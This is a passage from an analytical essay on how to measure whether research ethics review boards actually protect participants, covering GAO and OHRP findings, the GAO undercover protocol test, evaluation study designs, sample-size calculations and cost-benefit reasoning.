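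Later counts have similar limits. The President's Commission's *Compensating for Research Injuries* (1982) examined injury data from the University of Washington, the Quincy Research Center and a Michigan prison where companies tested new drugs on inmates. In 1978, Zarafonetis and colleagues had reported 64 medically significant events at the prison across 805 studies with about 29,000 participants, or one for every 26 years of participation. The commission thought it appropriate to compensate people injured by research. But according to the National Academies' *Compensation for Research Injuries*, it found so few serious injuries that it could not tell whether a compensation scheme was needed. It recommended an experiment with different schemes.

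More recently, *Quantifying the Risks of Non-oncology Phase I Research in Healthy Volunteers* (Emanuel and colleagues, 2015) pooled 394 early drug trials at Pfizer, in which 11,028 healthy volunteers received a study drug. Thirty-four had a serious adverse event (usually one that puts someone in hospital or worse), and trial staff attributed 11 of these to the drug. Nobody died, which is reassuring about this kind of trial, but zero deaths among 11,028 people is still compatible with a true death rate of about one in 3,700. The trials all came from one large company with experienced staff and its own strong reasons to avoid injuring volunteers, so they can't show what the ethics committees added.

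Injury counts also miss wrongs that injure nobody. The sociologist Bradford Gray interviewed 51 women in a study of a drug for inducing labour and reported in 1975 that 20 of them learned from his interview that they were research subjects, although they had signed consent forms. The Michigan prison's low injury rate does not show that inmates were free to refuse, and doubt about that was largely why federal rules restricted research on prisoners in 1978. If someone published the chatbot transcripts of the psychologist's 300 patients, each patient could suffer a serious breach of privacy that a table like Cardon's would not record.

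### Why injury reports can't grade a board

Boards receive reports of harm, but a rise or fall in the number is not a reliable measure of a board's performance. These harms are usually counted as adverse events, a term that covers any unfavourable medical occurrence during a study, whether or not the study caused it. In a trial with seriously ill patients, most adverse events may come from the illness.

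Better protection can increase the number of reported events. Suppose 12 of the psychologist's 300 patients have suicidal thoughts during the study. Without the daily reading, three of them tell the staff, but with it the clinician finds ten and gets them help. Reported events more than triple even though the patients are safer.

The number of injuries can also fall without any improvement in review. At Cardon's rates, a hospital with 1,000 participants in treatment studies and 1,000 in other research would expect about 26 disabling or fatal injuries a year. If the next year it had 500 participants in treatment studies and 1,500 in other research, it would expect about 13, even if the board had not changed how it works. An evaluator could adjust for the type of study, but not easily for how ill the patients were or how carefully the staff reported injuries.

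The SUPPORT trial of oxygen levels for premature babies shows how misleading a death count can be. It ran at 22 US sites from 2004 to 2009 and assigned babies to a lower or a higher range of oxygen saturation, both within the professional guidelines of the time. Fewer babies in the lower group developed an eye disease that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. According to GAO, the American Academy of Pediatrics then changed its guidelines to favour higher levels. The deaths were therefore evidence of a danger in accepted care that babies outside the trial also faced.

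The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees IRBs for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), faulted the lead site's board over consent. It concluded in 2013 that the board had approved forms that left out foreseeable risks, including the higher risk of death in the lower group. This omission would have been just as serious if every baby had survived. A count of deaths would have made the boards at all 22 sites look bad without revealing the problem with the consent forms, which the boards were responsible for reviewing.

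### Requests for evaluation since 1975

People have been asking for evidence about review boards for almost as long as federal law has required them. Gray, who published an assessment of review committees in 1975, a year after the National Research Act, was among the first to call for evaluation. In 1998 the HHS Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, warned that without ways to evaluate IRBs, regulators had limited means to hold them accountable. The office recommended that NIH, the FDA and OHRP's predecessor hold symposia with IRBs to discuss performance measures.

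HHS then hired the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine), which produced reports in 2001 and 2003. The institute recommended that research sponsors fund work on evaluation criteria. According to OHRP officials, the reports discussed related concepts but gave no specific criteria for judging an IRB's performance. OHRP and the FDA told GAO that they had not hired anyone since to develop such criteria. In 2011 a presidential commission on bioethics asked OHRP and other agencies to support systematic ways of assessing how well participants are protected, but GAO found that the agencies had not put any into practice.

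The government came closest to collecting outcome data when it revised the Common Rule and considered making investigators report adverse events to a central federal database. OHRP officials believed the database could have been used to compare adverse-event rates across IRBs. Many commenters objected that data from such varied sources and settings would not support general conclusions, and the agencies left the database out of the final rule.

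The commenters were right that the database could not rank IRBs, for the reasons the hospital example illustrates. But dropping the whole database for that reason also gave up an easier use, which was measuring how often each type of research injures people. Anyone estimating a baseline harm rate needs that figure, and a telephone survey from the 1970s is a poor substitute for it.

The final rule did add one new source of evidence by requiring anyone who runs a federally supported clinical trial to post one of its IRB-approved consent forms on a public website. Outsiders can check those forms for missing risks, as OHRP did for the oxygen trial, but the forms don't show whether participants understood them or came to harm.

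In 2023, GAO recommended that HHS convene stakeholders to examine ways of measuring IRB effectiveness, much as the Inspector General had recommended 25 years earlier. The report described funding as one obstacle. One expert and an NIH official said there was little money for such research, and the FDA said it would need extra funding to take part. Some experts also told GAO that the need to measure effectiveness had become more urgent, because many institutions must now rely on an outside IRB for studies at several sites and have no way to judge its quality.

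### What researchers have studied

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American boards. The studies showed that boards interpret and apply the same regulations differently, but did not supply a validated measure of how well a board protects people. Abbott and Grady concluded that the field needs clearer expectations of what review should achieve, and that data on the risks participants actually experience would help.

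Nicholls and colleagues (2015) searched more widely in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, including studies from other countries and studies of people's opinions. The 198 articles they reviewed give a good idea of what researchers have preferred to measure. Articles could cover more than one topic.

| Topic | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boards' structures and procedures | 104 | 53% |
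| How boards make decisions | 71 | 36% |
| Time taken | 54 | 28% |
| Costs | 24 | 12% |
| Monitoring after approval | 23 | 12% |
| Research participants' views | 4 | 2% |

Nicholls and colleagues found that outcomes relating to the protection of participants were among the least studied. Sixteen articles discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a measurable definition of either term. They found no controlled trial of a review procedure, randomised or not. Their search may have missed some, since it covered only articles in English up to March 2014 and left out many social science databases. But GAO cites four reviews for the absence of validated measures, the latest from 2020, so the gap had not closed by then.

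Only two of the 198 articles followed anything over time. One traced the projects that a British ethics committee had approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that researchers had completed 43% and abandoned 20%. This is useful evidence about abandoned research, but the study did not measure what happened to the participants. The other analysed the numbers and types of projects submitted to a committee and the changes the committee required.

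The review regime itself creates some of the obstacles. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to follow up trials that had received ethical approval, but they struggled to get approval for their own study because they had not obtained the trial researchers' consent to read the applications. Researchers' privacy deserves some weight, but a committee that strictly requires their consent makes it very hard for outsiders to find out whether its approvals were sound.

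### What inspectors and boards record

Federal inspectors check whether IRBs follow the regulations. GAO counted 88 OHRP inspections between 2010 and 2021, an average of about seven a year, and 59 of them had specific causes such as allegations of misconduct. OHRP oversees boards at about 1,640 organisations, so visiting each one once at that rate would take more than two centuries. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year over the same period, enough to reach about 13% of the organisations it oversees.

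The two agencies' results are hard to reconcile. The FDA put only 4% of its inspections in its most serious category, while OHRP found that the IRB had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections, though it did only 29. OHRP's figure is higher partly because it includes less serious violations. OHRP also inspects more thoroughly. It sends eight to ten inspectors, who read the files of 30 to 50 studies and watch the board meet, while the FDA sends one or more inspectors, who sample up to three protocols. An IRB's chance of a bad result therefore depends partly on which agency visits.

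Some of OHRP's findings bear on protection, such as boards that approved studies without enough information about the risks and consent forms that did not explain the risks adequately. But an inspector who finds such an approval does not establish whether anyone in the study was harmed. OHRP told GAO that it had not moved staff into inspections, partly because its recent routine visits had uncovered no major systemic problems. GAO pointed out that OHRP might have few findings because it did so few inspections. OHRP completed one routine inspection in 2018 and one in 2019.

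GAO also asked 11 organisations that operate IRBs what they measure about themselves.

| What they record | Organisations out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Any performance data, mostly on operations or compliance | 9 |
| Unanticipated problems, researchers' noncompliance or participants' complaints | 3 |
| IRB members' opinions of the review process | 2 |
| Participants' experiences | 1 |

GAO chose the 11 for variety, so these numbers can't be used to estimate national percentages. The group was probably more diligent than average, because eight of the 11 were accredited, compared with about 200 of the roughly 1,800 organisations that operate IRBs nationally. Accreditors review an organisation's policies and interview its staff, but some experts told GAO that accreditors do not audit the board's decisions or talk to participants. OHRP and FDA officials said there was no evidence that accreditation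 improves an IRB's quality.

The one organisation that surveys participants comes closest to measuring protection. One such questionnaire, the Research Participant Perception Survey, asks whether the consent form included the risks, whether people could understand it and whether it prepared them for what happened. Answers to the last question could reveal failures that would not appear in injury reports. But the organisation surveys only participants at its own sites, not those at other institutions for which its board reviews studies. Officials at three IRBs said they lack contact details for participants at such outside sites. As more studies move to a single outside IRB, this kind of evidence may become harder to collect.

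Even the reported number of protocols that each board reviews is unreliable. OHRP's registry asks every IRB for this figure, and both agencies use it to decide which boards to inspect. GAO found 96 organisations that had entered the same figure for each of their boards, 301 boards in all. OHRP took this to mean that each board in an organisation had reviewed the same number of protocols. But one organisation with eight boards told GAO that it had entered the combined total for each one. Another had included protocols that an outside IRB had reviewed, and its true total was about half of what it had entered for a single board.

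These errors would make harm rates calculated from the registry unreliable. Suppose an organisation's eight boards review a total of 800 protocols, and four of the studies seriously injure someone. The true rate is one study in 200. If the organisation enters 800 for each board, the registry will show 6,400 protocols and the rate will appear to be one in 1,600. An organisation with the same true rate that reported correctly would look eight times as dangerous. OHRP said it did not verify the counts because they were comparable to what it saw during inspections, but it inspects fewer than 1% of IRBs a year.

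### The government's response since 2023

HHS agreed with GAO's recommendations and asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, what "effectiveness" should mean, listing options such as avoiding harm, securing informed consent, treating participants fairly and applying the regulations consistently. SACHRP replied in October 2023 with a definition borrowed from a 2021 article by Lynch and colleagues, in which a high-quality IRB has well-trained and well-supported members who deliberate carefully, promote participants' protection and understanding, and avoid excessive burdens on researchers. The definition is a fair description of a good board, but it doesn't explain how an evaluator could observe whether anyone is better protected.

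For the short term, SACHRP recommended more money for inspections, peer review and training, while acknowledging that these are only proxies for effectiveness. It noted, for example, that well-trained members can still have too many protocols to read. It also proposed convening outside groups, including evaluation experts, and developing common definitions and new tools for measuring quality and effectiveness. For the longer term, it wanted government inquiries and research grants to determine how best to measure effectiveness. It warned that compulsory accreditation would probably close many smaller IRBs, such as those at colleges without a medical school.

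Leaving the research grants for later seems a mistake. Nobody has shown that boards with more inspections or better-trained staff have fewer injured participants, so HHS could spend heavily on both without learning whether they help. SACHRP could argue that the government already knows how to carry out inspections, while research on measurement may take years. But the government could do both at once. If it chose at random which boards received extra inspections or training first, the same spending would produce evidence about whether they work.

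According to GAO's public record of how agencies respond to its recommendations, OHRP and the FDA formed a working group on effectiveness in October 2023. OHRP then asked the 21 other agencies and departments that follow the Common Rule what they thought of SACHRP's advice, and the two offices discussed the subject with stakeholders and outside experts. GAO called these promising steps.

In May 2024 the FDA reported that independent IRBs reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection in 2023 and 2024. It calculated that inspecting every IRB once in five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, three times what it could manage. It decided to inspect independent boards at least every five years and to set no fixed schedule for the rest. This policy is sensible because it directs scarce inspectors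 towards the boards whose mistakes could affect the most people, but it is based on the volume of research and not on any measure of harm.

OHRP moved more slowly. It planned to have the registry prompt IRBs for accurate protocol counts, and in early 2024 a magazine article explained why accuracy matters. In April 2024 HHS said it would probably take two to three years to work out which IRBs OHRP should inspect.

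In May 2026 GAO still listed both of its recommendations to OHRP, on protocol counts and on inspections, as open. It listed its recommendation on measuring effectiveness as partially addressed, and the latest step it described dated from June 2024. HHS may have done more since then that GAO has not recorded. The recorded steps were meetings, consultations and a working group, and none had yet produced a measure of effectiveness that an IRB could use.

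## Methods that could estimate the protective effect

Institutions mostly assess a review body by describing its members, its paperwork and what researchers think of it. A better method is to test whether reviewers notice dangers in a project. The strongest methods compare what happens to people in projects that received different amounts of review, but they require many more projects and the cooperation of many more researchers.

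### Accreditation, audits and surveys

*On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024), the record of an OHRP and FDA webinar, reports a 2021 survey of administrators of accredited programmes by the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs. Of the 253 administrators surveyed, 103 replied, and about 73% of those thought accreditation had strengthened the protection of participants. They make up roughly 30% of everyone surveyed, and all of them ran programmes that had chosen accreditation. Injury counts from before and after accreditation would be better evidence, although institutions that seek accreditation may be improving anyway.

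An audit of minutes can come closer to measuring protection. The auditor picks approved projects at random, lists the serious risks in each protocol without seeing the minutes, and then checks the minutes to see whether the board discussed them. This estimates how often boards discuss the serious risks. SACHRP notes that federal inspections tend to emphasise easily measured items instead, such as whether enough members attended. Minutes only summarise the discussion, so a board that expects an audit can improve its score by writing longer ones.

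Surveys of researchers measure how they feel about their board. The IRB Researcher Assessment Tool has 45 items, according to *Cross-cultural validation of the IRB Researcher Assessment Tool*. Researchers rate how important each item would be in an ideal board and how well it describes their own, and the gap between the ratings shows where they are dissatisfied. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, the items include treating investigators with respect, keeping complete records, suggesting corrections to typos and viewing the protection of participants as the board's primary function. Researchers can judge a board's attitude from its letters, but they can't tell whether the letters prevented any harm.

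Participants know more about what happened to them, but they may not know who was responsible. Luke Gelinas, who chairs IRBs at the review company Advarra, told the webinar that participants can come to harm after an excellent review and escape harm after a poor one. A participant who had a bad experience of the consent process may also not know whether the approved process or the researcher's explanation was at fault. These are good reasons not to judge a board by one study, but they matter much less when comparing thousands of participants under two kinds of review, because bad luck would affect both groups about equally.

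In Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, Holly Fernandez Lynch, a research ethics scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, and her colleagues summarise their examination of ten instruments for assessing IRB quality. Some were only checklists or questionnaires. The instruments most often covered the type of review, members' expertise, training, and the maintenance of protocols. Eight had no way to assess what happened to participants. The other two used adverse events, failures of informed consent and participants' experiences.

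Lynch and colleagues describe structure and process as proxy measures. They recommend that instruments focus on who deliberates and how, and on the parts of review most likely to protect people, such as assessing risks and planning for adverse events. This would be an improvement, but it would still rely on expert judgement about which parts protect people. Lynch and colleagues say that researchers still need to check the components against outcomes. WHO (2023) has since issued a benchmarking tool, with Lynch among the contributors.

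Boards may also have little desire for a different kind of measure. Relias Media reports that Lynch and other researchers interviewed 20 IRB directors about the core elements of quality. The directors did not name participant protection or thoughtful review, and they were largely satisfied with the measures they already used, such as feedback from researchers and audits of internal processes.

### Peer audit

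In a peer audit, people who run other boards examine how a board reaches its decisions. The University of California and Stanford created a peer-audit network called CARE-Q. Its reviewers read the board's written procedures, interview staff, members and investigators, and watch the board meet. They consider whether the board is too demanding about minimal-risk studies and careful enough about riskier ones.

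Watching a meeting is better than asking members about it later, because they may misremember. But members may take more care when visitors are in the room. Benjamin Mooso, a co-chair of CARE-Q's executive committee, acknowledged that the audit is a snapshot and leaves out participants' experience. The audit also produces a professional opinion with no known error rate.

Auditors could estimate the protective effect by re-reviewing a random sample of 100 past submissions, including rejected ones. They would read each as the researcher first submitted it and list its serious flaws. They would do this without seeing the board's letters or knowing how the study turned out, because knowing about an injury would make the risk look obvious in hindsight. They would then open the board's files and count how many of these flaws the board had made the researcher fix.

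Suppose the auditors find 40 serious flaws and the board had dealt with 30 of them. Its estimated sensitivity is 75%, but only for the kinds of flaws auditors notice. If the projects contained another 20 flaws that both missed, the true figure would be 30 out of 60, or 50%. Auditors whose backgrounds differ from the board members' would reduce this problem. The auditors should also agree with one another on what counts as a serious flaw, because boards often follow their own precedents and a different judgement isn't always a mistake.

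This method has the advantage of using the board's real mix of projects, but nobody knows for certain which flaws those projects contained. GAO found in 2023 that peer audits, mock protocols and surveys had not yet been widely studied or adopted as measures of protection.

### GAO's undercover test

An evaluator who plants flaws in a mock protocol knows exactly what is wrong with it. The best-known test of this kind is in GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), testimony to a House subcommittee that had asked whether the IRB system was vulnerable to manipulation.

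GAO investigators invented a medical device company with a mailbox as its address. They wrote a protocol, deliberately vague in parts, for testing a device meant to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's published examples of "significant risk" devices. The investigators forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher, then sent the protocol to three independent review boards.

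| Board | What it asked for | Result | Its opinion of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consent form at a fifth-grade reading level | Unanimous approval | "probably very safe" |
| 2 | Results of the animal tests | Not approved, and GAO withdrew | "awful", "junk" |
| 3 | The diagram for recording incisions, and details of timing and location | Not approved, and GAO withdrew | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

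The investigators told the first board that the FDA had already cleared the device. The board's minutes show that it accepted this claim as a reason not to assess the risk further, although a quick search of the FDA's public database would have found no clearance. The board also approved the study without seeing the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. None of the three boards questioned the CV or the licence.

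ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identifies the first board as Coast IRB of Colorado. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new studies regulated by the FDA, and it later closed, according to GAO. Its ordinary records might not have aroused suspicion, because the full board had met, asked for a modification, checked that the researcher made it and voted. An evaluator who counted modifications would have recorded that review changed the project.

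GAO also tested whether it could avoid review by a real board. It invented a board, registered it with HHS and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked the fake board to approve a new site for an ongoing trial that involved invasive surgery, and GAO declined. HHS approved an application in which the fake device company named the fake board as its reviewer. Submitting a mock protocol tests only the board that receives it, so it doesn't measure how easily a reckless researcher could find or invent a more lenient one.

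One approval in GAO's test was enough to show that the system was vulnerable, which was what Congress had asked about. The test is much weaker evidence of how often boards catch dangerous studies. Two of three boards refused the protocol, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for the true share. GAO also chose boards whose initial paperwork looked less burdensome than others', so they may have been less careful than average.

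The test also combined a dangerous protocol with forged documents, and a board might be good at spotting hazards in honest applications but poor at detecting fraud. The investigators submitted no sound protocol for comparison, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate, and a board that refused everything would have passed.

### Computing sensitivity from planted flaws

A larger test would plant many flaws in mock protocols, mix these with sound ones and send them all through the board's ordinary queue. Some English committees that knew they were taking part in an exercise raised extra issues, so reviewers should not know which protocols are invented. Before the test, outside experts should agree that each planted flaw is serious and that the other protocols are sound.

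Suppose a board finds 14 of 20 planted flaws. Its estimated sensitivity is 14/20, or 70%. To calculate the uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20) = 0.10

95% interval ≈ 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.10, or about 50% to 90%

This formula is rough for small samples. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate, gives 48% to 85%, so the board might miss anywhere from about one in seven such flaws to about half. Narrowing the margin to 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 flaws, and narrowing it to 5 points would take about 320.

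The interval assumes that the 20 flaws are independent tests, which they aren't if the evaluator puts four in each of five protocols. A tired reviewer might miss all four in one protocol. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between flaws in the same protocol, the 20 flaws carry about as much information as 10 or 11 independent ones. Spreading the flaws over more protocols is therefore better, although each protocol takes time to write and review.

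A single percentage also doesn't show which flaws the board missed. A board that finds 14 of 20 flaws protects participants less if the six it missed are lethal doses than if they are vague sentences in consent forms. The report should give results by type of flaw and count a flaw as found only if the board required the researcher to fix it before proceeding.

Evaluators rarely run such tests. Jon Newlin, who directs operations for a research protection programme in New York State, told Relias Media that the tests are cumbersome, and easier to do with independent boards than with an institution's own. He suggested that a few people inside the institution could know about the plan and that the board could use the results only to improve its own work. That would make boards more willing to take part, but outsiders would learn nothing unless the board published its results.

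Even a perfect set of mock protocols measures only a board's sensitivity, not how many real projects are dangerous. A board could catch every planted flaw even if real applicants almost never made such mistakes. Estimating the baseline harm rate requires data on real projects and the people in them.

### Comparing what happens to people

Resnik's *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that studies of boards' membership, staffing, speed and consistency can't show whether boards work unless they also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. It recommends randomised trials or prospective cohort studies. The Association for Psychological Science's *The IRB Review System* similarly argues that, if the aim is to avoid hazards, only a falling rate of problems in actual experiments counts as success.

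Nobody can know that a proxy is good without checking it against outcomes at least once, so Resnik's argument holds even for people who find proxies more practical because outcomes are so rare and dependent on luck. He is also right to include violations of participants' rights, which are easier to study because they can be more common than injuries. If 40% of participants can't name the main risk of their study and better review would cut this to 30%, interviews with about 350 people under each kind of review would probably be enough to detect the difference.

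**Random follow-up.** Some projects legally proceed without a board's review, such as exempt ones in the United States. An institution could draw 300 of them at random, contact the researchers and some participants, and ask about injuries, distress, breaches of privacy and whether people knew they were in a study. This would estimate the baseline harm rate for exempt projects and show whether the exemption categories are too broad. It can't give the baseline for riskier projects, because the exempt ones are supposed to be safer. Boards don't appear to do this routinely. Penn State audits studies after approval, but its programme starts before anyone enrols and advises the researchers, so it changes the projects an evaluator would want to observe.

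An evaluator can compare projects from before and after a change in review. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* (Selker, Welch and colleagues, 2020) did this at ten US medical research centres that introduced or modified committees to check the scientific quality of protocols. Independent reviewers scored 60 protocols from each period without knowing the period, the investigators or the centre. Scores did not differ significantly between the two periods, although people at the centres thought the committees had helped.

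The null result is weak evidence that the committees were useless. Six of the ten centres already had such committees, most of which followed the recommendations fairly closely, so much of the comparison was between similar arrangements. With 60 protocols in each period, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. It also measured protocol quality, not harm to participants. But the study is more convincing than the interviews because the scorers had no reason to favour either period.

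**Staggered introduction.** A university could introduce a new review regime in three of its 12 departments each quarter, in random order. An evaluator would compare departments that already have the regime with those still waiting, during the same months. Anything that affected the whole university would affect both groups, so a general trend would not be mistaken for an effect of review, as it can be in a before-and-after study.

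This design includes the effect of deterrence, since researchers in a reviewed department may decide not to propose reckless projects. It can fail if researchers in the waiting departments rush risky projects through before review reaches them. It can also fail if the new regime requires people to report injuries, because recorded harm would then rise where review began. Somebody outside the regime should therefore collect the injury data in all 12 departments from the start.

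**Projects near a threshold.** Suppose an office scores every project for risk from 0 to 100 and sends those at 50 or above to the full board. Projects that score 48 or 49 are probably much like those that score 50 or 51, but only the second group gets full review. If fewer people are harmed just above the cutoff than just below it, full review probably made the difference. The evaluator can use existing records and doesn't have to change how the office treats any project.

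The estimate applies only to borderline projects, so it is little help in judging what the board does for a project that scores 90. It also fails if researchers adjust their answers to stay below 50. If 80 projects score 49 and only 20 score 50, researchers have probably done this. IRBs generally sort projects by category, so they would have to begin scoring them before anyone could use this method.

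**Random assignment.** The strongest design assigns projects to light or full review by lottery. The office identifies projects for which either level of review would be reasonable. A computer assigns each one after the researcher submits it, so nobody can write the protocol to suit the route. People who don't know the route record what happened to participants. The analysis includes projects withdrawn during review, because review can prevent harm by driving away dangerous projects.

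Comparing full review with light review estimates how much protection full review adds, which is less than the whole benefit of having a regime. Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trials of review, so the stronger designs still seem to be mostly proposals.

### When is it right to randomise review?

People in the lightly reviewed studies would bear extra risk for the sake of knowledge about review, without having agreed to it. This objection is decisive for some projects. It would be indefensible, for example, to assign a drug trial to light review when experienced reviewers agree that the proposed dose could kill somebody.

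The ethical objection to randomising review is much weaker where competent people disagree about whether full review adds anything. The Common Rule allows a board to send a study to a full meeting even if it qualifies for expedited review, and an institution can choose to review exempt projects. Randomising studies among these options gives every participant at least the protection that the law requires. Where an institution plans to add review that it can't provide everywhere at once, a lottery for who goes first takes no existing review away from anyone. One centre in Selker and colleagues' study could have used such a lottery, because its leaders wanted evidence that scientific review was valuable before fully supporting it.

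Chance already affects how much scrutiny a project gets, since committees that receive the same application often reach different decisions. Random assignment would let researchers learn from that variation. But this argument justifies a trial only if the trial has its own safeguards. Reviewers on the light route must be able to send a project to the full board if they see a serious danger, and an independent monitor should be able to stop the trial if one group is clearly faring worse. It is less clear whether participants should be told about the trial or asked for consent. Asking thousands of them to consent to a method of reviewing paperwork may be impractical, but telling them about it would take little effort.

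The trial should also be large enough to give a clear answer, because a small trial would impose the same uncertainty on its participants and probably produce no useful findings.

### How many projects a comparison needs

The number of projects depends mainly on how rare the harm is. Let p₁ be the share of projects that cause harm under light review and p₂ the share under full review. The standard approximation for each group is:

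n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a 5% two-sided test, so if review made no difference, the trial would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 gives 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the part in square brackets is 0.0149 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is about 4,700. The table shows the required n at other baseline rates when full review halves the harm, and how long an institution with 1,000 eligible projects a year would need.

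| Harm under light review | Harm under full review | Projects per group | Time at 1,000 projects a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | About 430 | Under 1 year |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 | About 9 years |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 | About 94 years |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | About 470,000 | About 940 years |

In the last three rows, the trial would need about 47 harmful projects in the light group and half as many in the other. The number of harms determines how informative the comparison is, so the trial needs about ten times as many projects for each tenfold fall in the harm rate.

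Halving the harm is also an optimistic assumption, because light review may already catch the worst projects. If full review cut harm only from 1% to 0.8%, the trial would need about 35,000 projects per group. It would need even more if the evaluator randomised whole boards instead of single projects, because projects reviewed by the same board tend to have similar outcomes.

No single IRB could run most of these trials, but a network could run some of them. Fifty institutions with 200 eligible projects a year each would reach 4,700 projects per group in about a year. They would need over nine years to reach the sample size in the 0.1% row, and they could not study harms that occur in one project in 10,000.

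Often there are no harms to compare. If harm occurs in a share p of projects, the chance of seeing none in n projects is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np ≈ 3, so the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. After 300 projects without harm, a rate of up to about 1% is still plausible, and after 3,000, a rate of up to about 0.1%. The upper limit given earlier for deaths among Pfizer's healthy volunteers comes from the same rule.

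The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If follow-up catches only half of the harmful projects, the bound doubles to 6/n.

### Near misses and severity scores

A near miss is an event that could easily have harmed someone but didn't. In the psychologist's chatbot study, for example, a patient might write about a plan for suicide and staff might reach them in time. Near misses are useful because they are usually more common than injuries. Suppose serious harm occurs in 0.1% of projects and near misses in 2%. Detecting a halving of near misses would take about 2,300 projects per group, compared with 47,000 for serious harm.

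This saving depends on the assumption that review reduces near misses and serious harms in about the same proportion. A board might prevent common mix-ups but not rare, fatal drug interactions, in which case near misses would fall while deaths stayed the same. Where harms are common enough to count, researchers can test the assumption by checking whether the changes that reduce near misses also reduce injuries.

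Counts of near misses, like injury reports, increase when staff look harder. In a trial, an outside team should search for near misses in the same way in both groups, for example by reading a random sample of transcripts from each.

Severity scores help because they record how serious a harm was as well as whether it occurred. Suppose that under full review, some participants who would have been hospitalized have a day of mild distress instead. A count of projects with any harm would not change, but a score that gives 1 point for brief distress and 5 for a hospital stay would fall.

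The score assumes that the points can be added together. Suppose a day of distress counts as 1 point and a death as 10. Under light review, 100 people have a day of distress and nobody dies, which totals 100 points. Under full review, 50 people have a day of distress and four die, which totals 90. Full review scores better, although almost anyone would rather be in the light-review group. The trial of oxygen levels for premature babies raised the same problem, with a trade-off between eye disease and deaths. Evaluators should therefore fix the points before they see the results and publish the number of people at each level of severity, so that readers who would weigh the harms differently can recalculate the total.

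## Setting burden against benefit

Severity points let an evaluator compare harms with one another. To compare harm with burden, she needs a scale that covers both, which is usually money. On that scale, a review regime pays for itself when

N × p × e × H > C

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Projects that the body reviews in a year |
| p | Baseline harm rate, with the other safeguards still in place |
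| e | Share of the harm that review prevents |
| H | Average loss from each harm |
| C | Total burden for the year, including delay and abandoned research |

If H includes a value for each death, the evaluator has to use the same value in C for deaths caused by delay.

The share e is broader than a reviewer's sensitivity, because it also reflects deterrence and changes that only partly work. If a required change creates a new danger, e falls. In *The Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards* (2007), the law professor David Hyman describes a multisite study in which 12 sites asked for provisions that increased the risk to participants.

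### Two regimes with the same burden

The figures in this example and the next few are invented. Suppose a body reviews 1,000 projects a year at a total burden of $7 million. Without review, 1% of the projects, or ten, would each cause a loss of $1 million. Review therefore has to prevent 70% of the $10 million in losses to break even.

Now suppose the number of projects and the burden stay the same, but each project has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is 0.1 disasters a year, or $1 billion, and review has to prevent only 0.7% of it for the benefit to match the burden.

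The next table gives the share of harm that review must prevent for other values of p and H.

| Baseline harm rate | H = $100,000 | H = $1 million | H = $10 million | H = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Can't pay | 70% | 7% | 0.007% |
| 0.1% | Can't pay | Can't pay | 70% | 0.07% |
| 0.01% | Can't pay | Can't pay | Can't pay | 0.7% |

"Can't pay" means that the burden of review would exceed its benefit even if review prevented every harm. Even if evaluators established that e was exactly 50%, they couldn't tell whether the regime was worth having without knowing which cell it belonged in. The cell depends on p and H, which institutions measure least often.

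Institutions know more about the burden, C, than about the benefit, but not enough to treat it as settled. According to CBHD's description of *The Censor's Hand*, Carl Schneider concludes that IRBs are of doubtful use to participants but clearly delay, distort and deter valuable research. Even if review does burden research, Silberman and Kahn found too little evidence for a valid estimate of how much.

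### When H is a guess

Any competent review body could probably prevent 0.7% of disasters, but disasters happen at most about once every ten years, too rarely for its record to show whether it had. If another laboratory ran the projects it stopped, the share of disasters it prevented, e, might be close to zero however well its members judged those projects.

A large enough guess for H will justify any burden. Suppose an advocate of review raises the loss from $10 billion to $10 trillion. Preventing 0.7% of it would then be worth $7 billion a year, or $7 million per project, which would justify a burden large enough to end most research. An opponent can do the same by supposing that one abandoned project would have prevented a $10 trillion pandemic. Neither has evidence about losses of that size.

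Solving for p instead gives a break-even rate, and people can then argue about whether it is plausible for a particular kind of research. If H is $10 billion, e is 50% and the burden is still $7 million, the benefit of review exceeds the burden when more than about one project in 700,000 would cause the disaster. That rate seems far too high an estimate for a survey of nurses, and it may be too low for an experiment that gives an AI model control of live computer systems.

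The condition also treats one $10 billion disaster as equal to 10,000 losses of $1 million. Many people would reasonably pay more to avoid the disaster, but the evaluator should state that extra weight separately so that readers can remove it.

### Ranges in place of single figures

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the result changes. Suppose the best guesses for 1,000 projects are a 1% harm rate without review, $2 million per harm, 50% of harm prevented and a $7 million burden. The regime then prevents $10 million of harm, for a net benefit of $3 million.

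| Input | Plausible range | Net result |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.1% to 3% | −$6 million to +$23 million |
| H | $0.5 million to $10 million | −$4.5 million to +$43 million |
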